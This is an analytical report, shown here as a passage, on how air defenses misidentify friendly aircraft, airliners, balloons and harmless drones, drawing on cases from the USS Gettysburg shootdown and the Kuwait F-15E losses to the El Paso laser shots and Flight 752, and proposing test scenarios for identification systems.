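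Labels could also change as they passed between data links. Link 16 had eight categories, but the older Link 11 had no "suspect", "assumed friend" or "neutral". A "suspect" track could arrive as "hostile" or "unknown", or not appear at all. Masinsin gives no example with an airliner, but one labelled "neutral" would also have had no matching category on Link 11. A test that used only Link 16 would miss this fault.

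Data links were also unreliable. Masinsin shows that USS Horne's connectivity on Link 11 ranged from less than 15 percent to about 80 percent. Heavy civil traffic could overload the equipment. A Marine Corps air-operations center could hold 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that. During an exercise off Virginia, traffic that included flights from Norfolk's civil airport exceeded the limit.

Four years after the 1999 exercise, Patriot crews in Iraq had similar problems. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone" because its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. A battery could not use a radar aircraft's correct label for a friendly jet if it never received the label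 or could not match it to its own track. The board did not claim that better links alone would have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, and it often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

Some of these faults still appeared in 2024, when USS Gettysburg shot down one American fighter and narrowly missed another. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) reports that Link 16 had repeatedly dropped out, old IFF returns stayed on displays, and IFF data did not match CEC tracks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared as "unknown" and the cruiser's crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Meanwhile, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw friendly tracks on a contact that others had treated as a missile.

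The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention link faults. Investigators also concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose. But the Navy later spent $55 million correcting Aegis, so it evidently considered the equipment part of the problem. Neither the network nor the people in the group got the correct information to the cruiser's captain in time.

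### When more sensors repeat one mistake

These cases are a good argument for connecting more sensors. If one radar loses an aircraft behind a hill, another can maintain the track, so the aircraft keeps its number and label. Radars measure distance more precisely than bearing, so two radars in different places can locate an aircraft more precisely than one. Masinsin argues that this precision lets CEC distinguish aircraft that are close together without swapping their tracks. Better tracking helps protect a correctly labeled airliner, but it also helps preserve an incorrect label.

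Suppose five units share an air picture. One of them, a ship, swaps an airliner's track with another, so it labels the airliner "hostile" and sends the label over the data link. The other four units detect the airliner on their own radars, match it to the ship's track and adopt the label. Their radars confirm that an aircraft is there, but none of the four units has checked what it is. A crew that sees all five units holding the track as hostile may think each unit identified it independently, when four of them copied the ship's error.

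If each of five units had a 10 percent chance of mislabeling the airliner and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in one case in 100,000. If four of them always copied the fifth, all five would be wrong in 10 percent of cases. Software that counts the copied labels as separate evidence makes the same mistake as software that treats three missed IFF replies as independent.

Most SIAP measures would not reveal the problem. Every unit has one accurate track for the airliner, with the same number and label, so completeness, clarity and commonality are perfect. The swap changed the airliner's track number, which slightly lowers continuity, but only identification correctness shows that the label is wrong. If one unit labeled the airliner "neutral" instead, commonality would fall, but the airliner would probably be safer because the disagreement would give the crews a reason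 to check.

Testers can reproduce this by giving one unit false evidence about an airliner and counting how many others adopt its label. They can then correct the evidence and measure how long each unit keeps the wrong label, including one that has lost its data link and never receives the correction. In another run, a second unit could match the airliner's civil code and route to a flight plan. A sound system would give this new evidence more weight than the copied labels. If it follows the majority instead, four units with the wrong label will outvote the one with the right label, and adding more units that copy the label will make the mistake harder to correct.

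## Friendly aircraft off their expected route

When an aircraft sends no IFF reply and no other unit can confirm that it is friendly, a battery may have little besides the aircraft's position to identify it by. The position helps only if the battery knows where friendly aircraft should be.

### How an order becomes evidence

In American practice, an airspace control order lists the airspace control measures in force, with their boundaries, altitudes and times. A headquarters usually issues one a day and sends changes in between. A separate air tasking order lists the missions, with their call signs, times and IFF codes.

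A return corridor is a lane that friendly aircraft follow home through their own air defenses. An aircraft inside it at the right height, speed and time is probably friendly, because an enemy pilot would seldom match all of these by chance. An altitude block is a band of heights reserved for certain users, so an aircraft circling in the tankers' block is probably a tanker. An aircraft in a restricted zone for friendly drones is probably a drone, but one in a restricted zone that planners have cleared for missile fire is probably not friendly.

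An enemy who watches aircraft return can learn where the corridor is, so headquarters have to move it from time to time. Each time they do, somebody may miss the change.

An order setting flight corridors typically passes from the air headquarters to an air-defense headquarters, then to a battalion and then to the battery, whose crew load it into the computer or enter it by hand. Pilots get their copy at a briefing, perhaps hours before they fly home. Suppose a corridor moves at 2 p.m., and a pilot who took off at noon returns along the old one at 2:10. The battery has already loaded the change, so its display shows the aircraft outside the new corridor, even though the pilot and the crew have both followed the order they had.

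A scenario needs separate versions of the plan for the headquarters, the pilot and the battery. The crew's understanding of the plan may differ from all three.

### Innocent reasons for being in the wrong place

The table is a proposal for building these cases into a test.

| Reason | Vary in the aircraft | Vary in the order | Vary in the battery's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage | Slow, low and straight toward the runway, with radio and IFF working or dead | Nothing | With and without a warning that a damaged jet is coming |
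| Low fuel | Leaves the corridor to take the shortest way home | With and without an emergency route | With and without that route |
| Weather | A whole formation detours around a storm | Add a temporary corridor | The temporary corridor arrives on time, late or never |
| Outdated order | Follows the old corridor exactly | Move the corridor during the flight | New copy while the pilot has the old one, then the reverse |
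| Late tanker | Returns after its planned time, with the jets it was refueling | Extend its time slot, or let it expire | Shows the slot as closed |
| Changed landing sequence | Circles, or approaches from another side | Change the sequence by radio only | Keeps the old sequence |
| Ally on another network | Flies its own route correctly but reports its position on a link that the battery cannot read | List the route in the shared order or only in the ally's | With and without the route |

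Testers should change the aircraft's path and the battery's copy of the corridor in separate runs. A fighter 10 kilometers outside its corridor looks the same on the display as a fighter inside its corridor when the battery has drawn that corridor 10 kilometers too far south. A radio call to the pilot may fix the path, but it will not correct the battery's map.

Battle damage can break the transponder, the radio and the flight controls at once, so testers should let a single hit cause all three faults. A fighter damaged this way flies slowly and far from its route, sends no radio or transponder signals, and is one of the friendly aircraft a battery is most likely to misjudge.

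Allies sometimes fire on each other's aircraft. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone, but a radar malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the drone, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online. The article does not say whether incompatible networks played a part.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s as they approached their own carrier, USS Harry S. Truman, to land. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025, so the details below come from press accounts of it. According to those accounts, the incident had more to do with the cruiser's crew misunderstanding the plan than with the pilots departing from it.

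The Gettysburg was the strike group's air-defense command ship, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. According to The Aviationist, a planned ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two days because the East Coast was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea. One strike group official told investigators that the group never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

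The cruiser entered the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later, the strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, which the cruiser had not helped plan. Air Force Times reports that the air-defense briefing lacked the full approval of the air and missile defense commander and did not reach every unit. Investigators found that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the attack, the likely Houthi response or the "departure and return to force plan", which covers how aircraft leave and return to the ships.

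The times below follow Air Force Times and are apparently all in UTC, three hours behind Yemen.

| Time on 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches its attack |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis fire drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected; commanders switch strike jets to air defense |
| Before 23:25 | The jets head back to the carrier; a new watch takes over on the Gettysburg |
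| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18 that had been refueling other jets; its two crew members eject before the missile hits |
| 23:26 | It fires at another F/A-18, which had recently taken fuel from the first |

The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the switch to air defense surprised him, and he had raised his concern with his superiors. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Anything still flying toward the ships would look to them like an attack. Shortly before, the ship had also been fighting real missiles and drones, and the crew seemed unsure whether that attack was over.

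Several other sources of evidence failed around the same time. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on it, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the ship fired. The group's E-2D radar aircraft also had a radar problem, according to The War Zone, and the crew on watch was still relying on the ship's faulty IFF.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, on another defect, in the equipment for precise participant location and identification, the messages in which friendly units report their identity and position. Link 16 carries these messages, so they are also lost when the link fails. The return plan was the only protection that did not need a working radio, but the watch team did not understand it.

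The War Zone quotes investigators who cited the cruiser's deficient IFF and position reporting in their judgment of the captain. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists the IFF and radar faults, so that statement is probably wrong or refers to something narrower.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators still put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain, Hodges, in January 2025.

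The second shot should have been easier to prevent. The pilot saw the explosion ahead, then saw another missile turn toward his jet. He lit the afterburners and delayed ejecting, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

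The shots were only about a minute apart, so a correction that took five minutes could not have helped the second aircrew. Testers can measure this delay by having a simulated pilot report the mistake after the first launch and timing how long the firing crew takes to stop. They could also recreate the conditions that preceded the shots by changing the watch mid-scenario, leaving the IFF fault out of the handover and giving the firing crew an incomplete return plan.

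### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ruled out enemy fire, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, though other accounts blamed Iran.

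The official statement seemed to imply that ground-based missile batteries were responsible. Kuwait has several kinds, including Patriot and the older Hawk, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. But the Wall Street Journal then reported, citing sources familiar with the initial incident reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays that report and adds that, while the investigation continued, Central Command would not comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

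Later accounts agree that it was friendly fire. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) called it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, citing unnamed sources. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published a final finding on who fired. The Journal's account is more specific than Central Command's, but it rests on anonymous sources and early reports. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since "air defenses" can include fighters.

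It is also unclear whether the jets were off their route, whether their IFF worked and whether Kuwaiti forces had their flight plan, so we cannot conclude from this case that leaving a corridor caused the losses. The case is better evidence for the effect of a recent attack. A drone had just killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). A source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when radar detected the jets flying toward them. People who have just been attacked without warning may be less willing to wait for more evidence about the next aircraft they see.

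Testers can run both versions. If a battery fired, the scenario needs the battery's sensors, orders and crew. If a fighter pilot fired, the scenario also needs the pilot's radar and view of the target, and whatever a ground controller told the pilot. If one pilot shot down all three jets, testers should count three wrongful engagements but not treat them as three independent errors, because one mistaken belief may have caused all three.

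### A fighter outside its corridor

In a hypothetical test, a battery defends an air base ten minutes after a real missile attack. Aircraft approach across a front 100 kilometers wide, with a 10-kilometer-wide return corridor in the middle. A friendly fighter flies home inside the corridor, then repeats the flight 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 kilometers outside it. It makes each flight once with working IFF and once without. Testers record where the battery's software changes the fighter's label.

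Whether the change is defensible depends on how likely an aircraft in that position is to be hostile. Suppose 10,000 aircraft approach under these conditions, 9,500 friendly and 500 hostile. The hostile aircraft do not know where the corridor is, so they spread evenly across the front. They never answer IFF, and friendly aircraft fail to answer 5 percent of the time.

| Position | Friendly | Hostile | Chance hostile, IFF ignored | Chance hostile if silent, failures independent of position | Chance hostile if silent, failures linked to position |
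|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the corridor | 8,550 | 50 | 0.6% | 10% | 20% |
| 0–5 km outside | 665 | 50 | 7% | 60% | 27% |
| 5–15 km outside | 190 | 100 | 34% | 91% | 51% |
| 15–45 km outside | 95 | 300 | 76% | 98% | 86% |

In the last column, battle damage both silences aircraft and drives them off their route. The overall failure rate is still 5 percent, but half of the friendly aircraft more than 5 kilometers outside the corridor are silent, compared with a fifth of those up to 5 kilometers outside and about 2 percent of those inside.

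Suppose the software labels an aircraft hostile once it calculates a 90 percent chance that it is, and treats silence and position as independent evidence. It will then relabel the silent fighter as hostile 5 kilometers outside the corridor. But if damage can both silence an aircraft and put it off course, about half of the silent aircraft between 5 and 15 kilometers outside are friendly, so relabeling at 5 kilometers is not defensible. Software that accounted for this link would not reach 90 percent anywhere in the table.

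Beyond 15 kilometers, the chance is 86 percent, and whether to fire depends largely on time. If the battery detects the fighter 80 kilometers away and must decide by 20 kilometers, it has four minutes when the fighter is flying at 250 meters per second. In that time, it can ask headquarters about missing aircraft, call the pilot and have another unit send an IFF query. Labeling the fighter hostile at the start of those four minutes is much harder to defend than doing so in the last ten seconds, after every check has failed. Testers should therefore record the time remaining as well as the distance from the corridor.

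Changing the label from "friend" to "unknown" at the corridor's edge is reasonable under weapons tight, but not under weapons free.

When the fighter does send a valid reply, the battery should check that the reply came from that aircraft, but should not label the aircraft hostile because of its position. Even if the battery wrongly attached a friendly reply to one attacker in 1,000, fewer than 1 percent of the replying aircraft in the outermost band would be hostile.

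The result depends on whether the battery has the current order. Suppose headquarters has moved the corridor 20 kilometers north, but the battery still has the old order. Most friendly aircraft will then appear on its display 10 to 20 kilometers north of the old corridor. If the battery were certain to have the current order, and friendly aircraft were spread evenly within each band of the table, a hostile aircraft would be about 17 times as likely as a friendly one to appear in that strip. A 5 percent chance that the battery missed the move reduces that factor to about 2.

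Testers should also run every flight without the earlier attack. A missile attack may make hostile aircraft more likely, but it can also cause damaged or re-tasked friendly jets to return by unplanned routes. If the software relabels a silent fighter when it is 20 kilometers outside the corridor on a quiet day, but only 2 kilometers outside after an attack, its designers should justify the difference with evidence about both hostile and friendly aircraft.

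### Whether leaving a corridor shows hostile intent

There is some merit in treating a departure from the corridor as hostile, because friendly pilots know the corridor and have every reason to stay in it. In the example, 5 percent of all approaching aircraft are hostile, but 32 percent of those outside the corridor are. Also, if being inside the corridor counts in an aircraft's favor, being outside must count somewhat against it.

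If attackers don't know where a corridor is, few of them will have followed it, so an aircraft that leaves the corridor is less likely to be hostile than one that was never in it. Suppose that half of the 950 friendly aircraft outside the corridor had first flown along it for 30 kilometers, and that only 5 of the 500 attackers had done so by chance. An aircraft that followed the corridor and then left it would have about a 1 percent chance of being hostile, which is lower than the average for approaching aircraft. Software that uses only an aircraft's current position can't take this into account.

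The argument is stronger if the enemy has learned the route. If 100 attackers follow it before turning toward their targets, the chance rises to 17 percent. Testers should include such attackers. Otherwise, a system could pass by treating any aircraft that had once followed the route as friendly.

Even 17 percent is far from proof of intent. American forces use "hostile intent" to mean a threat of imminent force, and an aircraft's position alone is not a threat. A turn toward the base is not conclusive either, because a damaged fighter heading for the runway makes the same turn. A faster approach or a dive at something other than the runway would be better evidence, though failing controls could cause either.

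A battery with only seconds to decide whether to fire may have no better evidence than an aircraft's position. Commanders can reduce the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft by ordering weapons tight, which limits fire to targets identified as hostile, while friendly aircraft return, or by widening the return corridor after a battle. The safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended after the 2003 shootdowns would help only aircraft that could still fly them. For the others, a force could agree on a simple maneuver that a pilot without a radio can use as a signal, such as a long turn away from the base at a set distance. Testers should include a case in which the jet is too damaged to make the turn.

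## Birds, balloons and harmless drones

Small drones do not give the strong radar echo that a fighter does, and a radar sensitive enough to detect them also picks up a lot of clutter. Clutter means returns that the system should not treat as targets, such as echoes from hills, waves, rain and usually birds. An air defense handles clutter well if it filters out these returns before anyone has to look at them.

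An air defense must track harmless drones and light aircraft and avoid shooting them, so its software should not filter them out as clutter. If it filters out a medical helicopter, the crew will not know that the helicopter is flying behind the drone they are about to shoot. A crew can ignore a toy balloon as clutter, but not a balloon that carries people.

CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a document on counter-drone testing from a European standards body, groups birds, rotating devices and other aircraft as environmental clutter that can cause false positives. This grouping makes sense if the only goal is to find drones, but a weapon crew also has to know where the other aircraft are.

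### Why small, slow objects look alike

Radar cross-section expresses the strength of an object's echo as an area. It varies with angle and frequency, but a small quadcopter might have a cross-section of about 0.01 square meters, roughly the same as a large bird. A radar's maximum detection range is proportional to the fourth root of this area, so a radar that can detect an object with a cross-section of 10 square meters at up to 100 kilometers will detect the quadcopter only within about 18 kilometers.

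A size threshold does not reliably separate drones from harmless objects. A foil party balloon 45 centimeters across, treated as a metal sphere, would have a radar cross-section of about 0.16 square meters, 16 times that of the quadcopter. Any threshold low enough to include the drone would also include the balloon.

When a drone flies low, the radar beam also hits the ground, trees and buildings behind it, and their echoes can be far stronger than the drone's. Radars remove these echoes with a speed filter, which uses the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves toward or away from the radar. The shift doesn't measure sideways motion, so a drone flying at 20 meters per second, at 80 degrees to the radar's line of sight, appears to move at only 3.5 meters per second. A hovering drone appears stationary, so the filter can remove it along with the ground echoes,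 but a car on a highway can easily pass.

Moving parts add smaller shifts, called micro-Doppler. If a drone's rotor has a radius of 12 centimeters and turns 100 times a second, its tips move at about 75 meters per second. A bird's wings beat only a few times a second and produce a different pattern. However, the blades' echo is much weaker than the body's, so a radar may detect a drone well before it can pick up the pattern. A soaring bird and a gliding drone both produce little or no pattern. Micro-Doppler also cannot distinguish an attacker's quadcopter from a hobbyist's if both are the same model.

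Other sensors can help. Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*, survey detection by sound, cameras, radio receivers and combinations of these with radar. According to CEN, microphones can detect a drone up to about a kilometer away in quiet countryside but only a few hundred meters away in a noisy city. Radio receivers cannot detect a drone that follows a preset route without transmitting.

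Short detection ranges leave little time to compare this evidence. A crew that detects a drone 3 kilometers away and must stop it before it comes within 500 meters has about two minutes if the drone flies at 20 meters per second, and 50 seconds if it flies at 50 meters per second.

### What a lower threshold lets in

In an invented example, 20 drones, 1,000 birds and 10 balloons fly past a radar in one hour of the migration season. The table shows how many of them pass the speed filter at three settings.

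| Minimum speed toward or away from the radar | Drones | Birds | Balloons | Drones as a share of all tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 4 | 10 | 0 | 29% |
| 10 m/s | 14 | 450 | 2 | 3% |
| 5 m/s | 18 | 850 | 6 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 meters per second detects 10 more drones but also lets in 442 more birds and balloons. Lowering it further to 5 detects only 4 more drones and lets in another 404 birds and balloons. Suppose software then examines each track, recognizes every drone and mistakes 2 percent of the birds and balloons for drones. At the lowest threshold, it would report about 17 false drones and 18 real ones, though most of the real ones may be harmless.

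On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. General Glen VanHerck, who then led NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defense command, explained that operators normally filtered out slow objects as clutter but had since adjusted the speed settings to detect smaller and slower ones.

Over the next few days, fighters shot down three unidentified objects: one off northern Alaska on 10 February, one over the Yukon on 11 February and one over Lake Huron on 12 February. On 16 February, President Biden said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

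Such balloons had probably been drifting over North America all along. The filter change made them look like a sudden increase, just when a real intrusion had put everyone on alert. But the old settings had a drawback too, as VanHerck acknowledged that NORAD had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons. A force that lowers a threshold could first run the new setting in the background and count what appears, so that crews know how many slow objects to expect on an ordinary day.

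### A benign population for a counter-drone test

The table proposes a set of benign objects for testing a counter-drone system.

| Object | What testers should vary | Why a system might fire at it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Season, time of day, single birds and flocks | They resemble small drones in speed and echo |
| Balloons | Foil or rubber, loose or tethered, calm or windy weather | They can have a strong echo and drift into closed areas |
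| Hobby drones | Models that attackers also use, with and without a broadcast identity | They can be identical to an attacker's drone |
| Delivery drones | On route, diverted, and lowering a parcel | They hover over a site and release an object |
| Police and medical helicopters | Unscheduled flights and landings near the defended site | They fly low and may match no flight plan |
| Light aircraft without transponders | Height, speed and navigation errors | They can be as slow as a large attack drone and send no replies |
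| The defender's own drones | Announced or unannounced, with and without a working control link | They may carry no IFF and belong to another agency |

Testers need to know the season of a test because a week of testing in January can miss the spring and autumn migrations. They also need to know each object's true position. Drones, helicopters and light aircraft can carry position loggers, but testers would have to track wild birds with a second radar, cameras or human observers.

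Testers should report results separately for each type of object. A test with ten thousand birds and three helicopters would show almost nothing about errors with helicopters. By the 3/n rule, it would take 300 independent helicopter encounters with no wrongful engagement to bring the upper bound on that error rate down to about 1 percent. The errors also differ in severity, since shooting at a gull wastes a shot, while shooting at a helicopter can kill everyone aboard.

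Tests should probably include more harmless drones than hostile ones. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) classifies the people behind more than 200 drone incidents in Europe. About 64 percent were careless, ignorant of the rules or willing to break them without necessarily meaning harm. Criminals accounted for 25 percent and terrorists for 10 percent. These figures cover only reported incidents and leave out almost all flights that obeyed the rules, so the share of hostile drones among all flights must be far lower.

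### What the European trials measured

Makers of drone detectors often claim to detect 90 or 95 percent of drones. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian roboticist who helped lead COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded police research project, called these claims "worthless" without a standard test, according to Janes (2023). In response, the project developed CWA 18150, the CEN document described above. It is a pre-standard, not an official European standard. It covers detection, tracking and identification, but not weapons.

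The method allows a falconer to release a bird into the test area. Testers can also fly an authorized drone that leaves its approved route while still broadcasting its identity. Another run contains no intruding drone, so any report of one is a false alarm. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) also includes neutral drones in the simulation used to check the scoring.

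CEN's main false-alarm measure, the share of alarms that are false, is less useful for protecting benign objects because it depends on the mix of objects in the test, as does the precision of a "hostile" label. Flying fewer drones raises the rate even if the system treats the birds the same way. In a run without drones, a single false alarm gives a rate of 100 percent.

A rate per bird would avoid this, but the method does not track birds because they are not the detectors' targets. Testers can therefore count the alarms that birds cause, but not the birds that the system correctly ignored. Mohamoud and colleagues count a track as spurious if it represents no true object. If the record of true objects includes only drones, the scoring could also penalize a system that tracks a bird and correctly labels it "bird".

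CEN's test templates require a system to raise an alarm for every drone inside the monitored area, which could include a harmless one, such as a delivery drone on its approved route. That may be reasonable when an alarm only sends a police officer to look. But if an alarm can lead to a laser shot, a perfect score does not show that the system would spare the delivery drone.

The project held three trials. The Greek one represented an outdoor political rally, and the Belgian and Spanish ones represented borders at sea and on land. The drones carried GPS loggers, and evaluators compared their recorded paths with what each system reported. Police pilots flew some missions without telling the companies their routes in advance, to make the flying less regular.

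Mohamoud and colleagues processed output from more than 20 systems in two of the trials, but their agreement with the companies kept the results confidential. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* withholds the data on security grounds. Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber (2024) explain in *COURAGEOUS* that the maritime trial did not rank the systems because its purpose was to check the test method. The trials are good evidence that evaluators can collect and score the data, but outsiders cannot learn how often any system mistook a bird for a drone.

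### American airport tests and military demonstrations

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluated drone detectors at several American airports in 2016 and 2017. In a 2018 letter to airports, it reported that there was more radio interference than expected and that recognizing false positives, including other moving objects mistaken for drones, took operators a lot of work. The letter gave no false-alarm rates.

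A later FAA program chose five airports, including Atlantic City and Seattle-Tacoma, to test at least ten detection or defense systems. The FAA also tested detectors at Cape May, New Jersey, in April 2025. It does not appear to have published false-alarm rates for birds, balloons or harmless drones from either effort. An airport would be a good place to measure these rates because birds, helicopters and light aircraft fly nearby every day.

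Military demonstrations have produced even less public evidence. US Northern Command held its Falcon Peak counter-drone experiment at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in September 2025. Public accounts focused on the equipment and ways to stop drones without endangering people nearby, and did not include results for benign objects. In 2026, the most detailed public evidence came from the use of lasers on the Mexican border.

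### Two laser shots in Texas

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a military laser against an object near El Paso. The FAA still had safety concerns about the laser and closed the airspace over the city up to 18,000 feet. It planned a ten-day closure but lifted it after about eight hours.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a drone belonging to a Mexican drug cartel, but an unnamed official told NPR that the object now appeared to be a foil party balloon, according to Michigan Public (2026). CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* cites several sources who said CBP had shot down at least one party balloon. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) cites two sources who said the laser had brought down an object, and one of them called it a balloon.

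These reports make it likely that CBP hit a balloon, but all the sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. The words "at least one" leave open the possibility that CBP also hit a real drone.

About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP, according to members of Congress quoted in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026). The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA confirmed in a joint statement that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft, but they did not identify its owner.

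The evidence is stronger here than in the El Paso case because the agencies confirmed the shot and a congressional source said lawmakers had learned of it through official channels. The date is less certain. *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* (CBS News) places the shot on Wednesday, 25 February, but *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) places it on Thursday.

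If these accounts are right, the two shots involved different errors. At El Paso, the operators misclassified a balloon as a drone, which a closer look with a good camera might have prevented. At Fort Hancock, the crew correctly classified the object as a drone but misidentified it as a threat. A sharper image might not have helped, because the crew also needed to know whose drone it was. CBS News reports that CBP had not told the Pentagon about the flight. Testers can reproduce this case by flying another agency's drone without telling the crew.

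The military kept using lasers, shooting down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley in late August. *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) describes them as cartel drones. Officials did not initially say whether the drones were over American or Mexican territory, according to *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026).

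In September, military officials claimed that crews had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that the number of drones probing the border had fallen by 75 percent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). The drop suggests the laser may have deterred smugglers, though they could also have moved elsewhere. Neither number measures how many balloons, birds or friendly drones the crews encountered and spared. If a crew shot down a balloon and wrongly recorded it as a drone, the mistake would count as a success.

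### The opposite error at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. American officials initially said the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone that was returning at about the same time. The press later reported that, according to an initial military review, the drone may instead have flown too low for the base to detect.

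If the first explanation is right, the defenders were too willing to treat a drone as friendly. If the second is right, they never had a track to identify, so stricter identification rules would not have helped. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so testers should try both.

Testers could send the base's own drone home on schedule, with an attacker of similar size one minute behind it. In another run, they could delay the friendly drone by 20 minutes so that the attacker arrives at the expected time. A system that relies only on the schedule would spare the attacker and might then fire at the friendly drone. Repeating both runs with the attacker at different heights would show whether the radar detects it early enough for the crew to compare it with the friendly drone.

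## Missile and drone raids in open civil airspace

The defenders at Tower 22 faced a single attacking drone. In a larger raid, dozens of missiles and drones can arrive within minutes over a country whose airports are still open. Some airliners take off because nobody has told the controllers to stop them. Others turn back, or fly on without knowing about the attack.

Testing the raid and the airliners separately would miss how each makes the other harder to handle. A raid leaves the crew less time for each decision, fills the channels a battery uses to ask about doubtful tracks, and gives the crew good reason to expect the next track to be hostile. Airliners add to the tracks the crew has to ask about, and airliners that divert leave the routes that would have helped to identify them.

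Delays can grow much faster than the number of queries. Suppose a coordination center can answer an average of four queries a minute, and its batteries normally send two. If queries arrive at random and take varying times to answer, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 15 seconds before the center starts on a query. If a raid raises the load to 3.6 queries a minute, the average wait becomes 2 minutes 15 seconds. After 20 seconds, 79 percent of queries would still be waiting, compared with 26 percent before the raid. Testers who only delete a fixed share of messages would miss this effect, because the delay depends on how many tracks, including airliners, the batteries ask about.

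### The shootdown of Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected a counterattack, so it put its air defenses on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units to positions around Tehran. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) found that civil traffic at Tehran's international airport was nevertheless normal. Eight airliners took off between the missile attack and the departure of Flight 752.

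Iran's military had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner for an attacker "very high" for flights across the Iraqi border, "high" on four air routes near the border and "low" for departures from Tehran. It protected the Tehran departures only by requiring military approval before each aircraft started its engines. Flight 752 received this approval, but nobody has shown that the missile unit received the flight's details.

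The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles, with a range of 12 to 16 kilometers. The table follows Iran's final report, as Global Affairs Canada summarizes it.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:54 | The unit moves about 100 meters, and its crew fails to realign it with north |
| 6:07 | The unit switches from standby to operation |
| 6:12 | Flight 752 takes off, late because the airline had to unload baggage |
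| 6:13:56 | The operator detects it |
| 6:14:19 | The operator reports the target to the coordination center, but the message does not get through |
| 6:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 6:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the airliner and 20 seconds after trying to report it, although an Iranian general had said the operator had only 10 seconds to decide. Security camera footage confirms that the launches were about 30 seconds apart.

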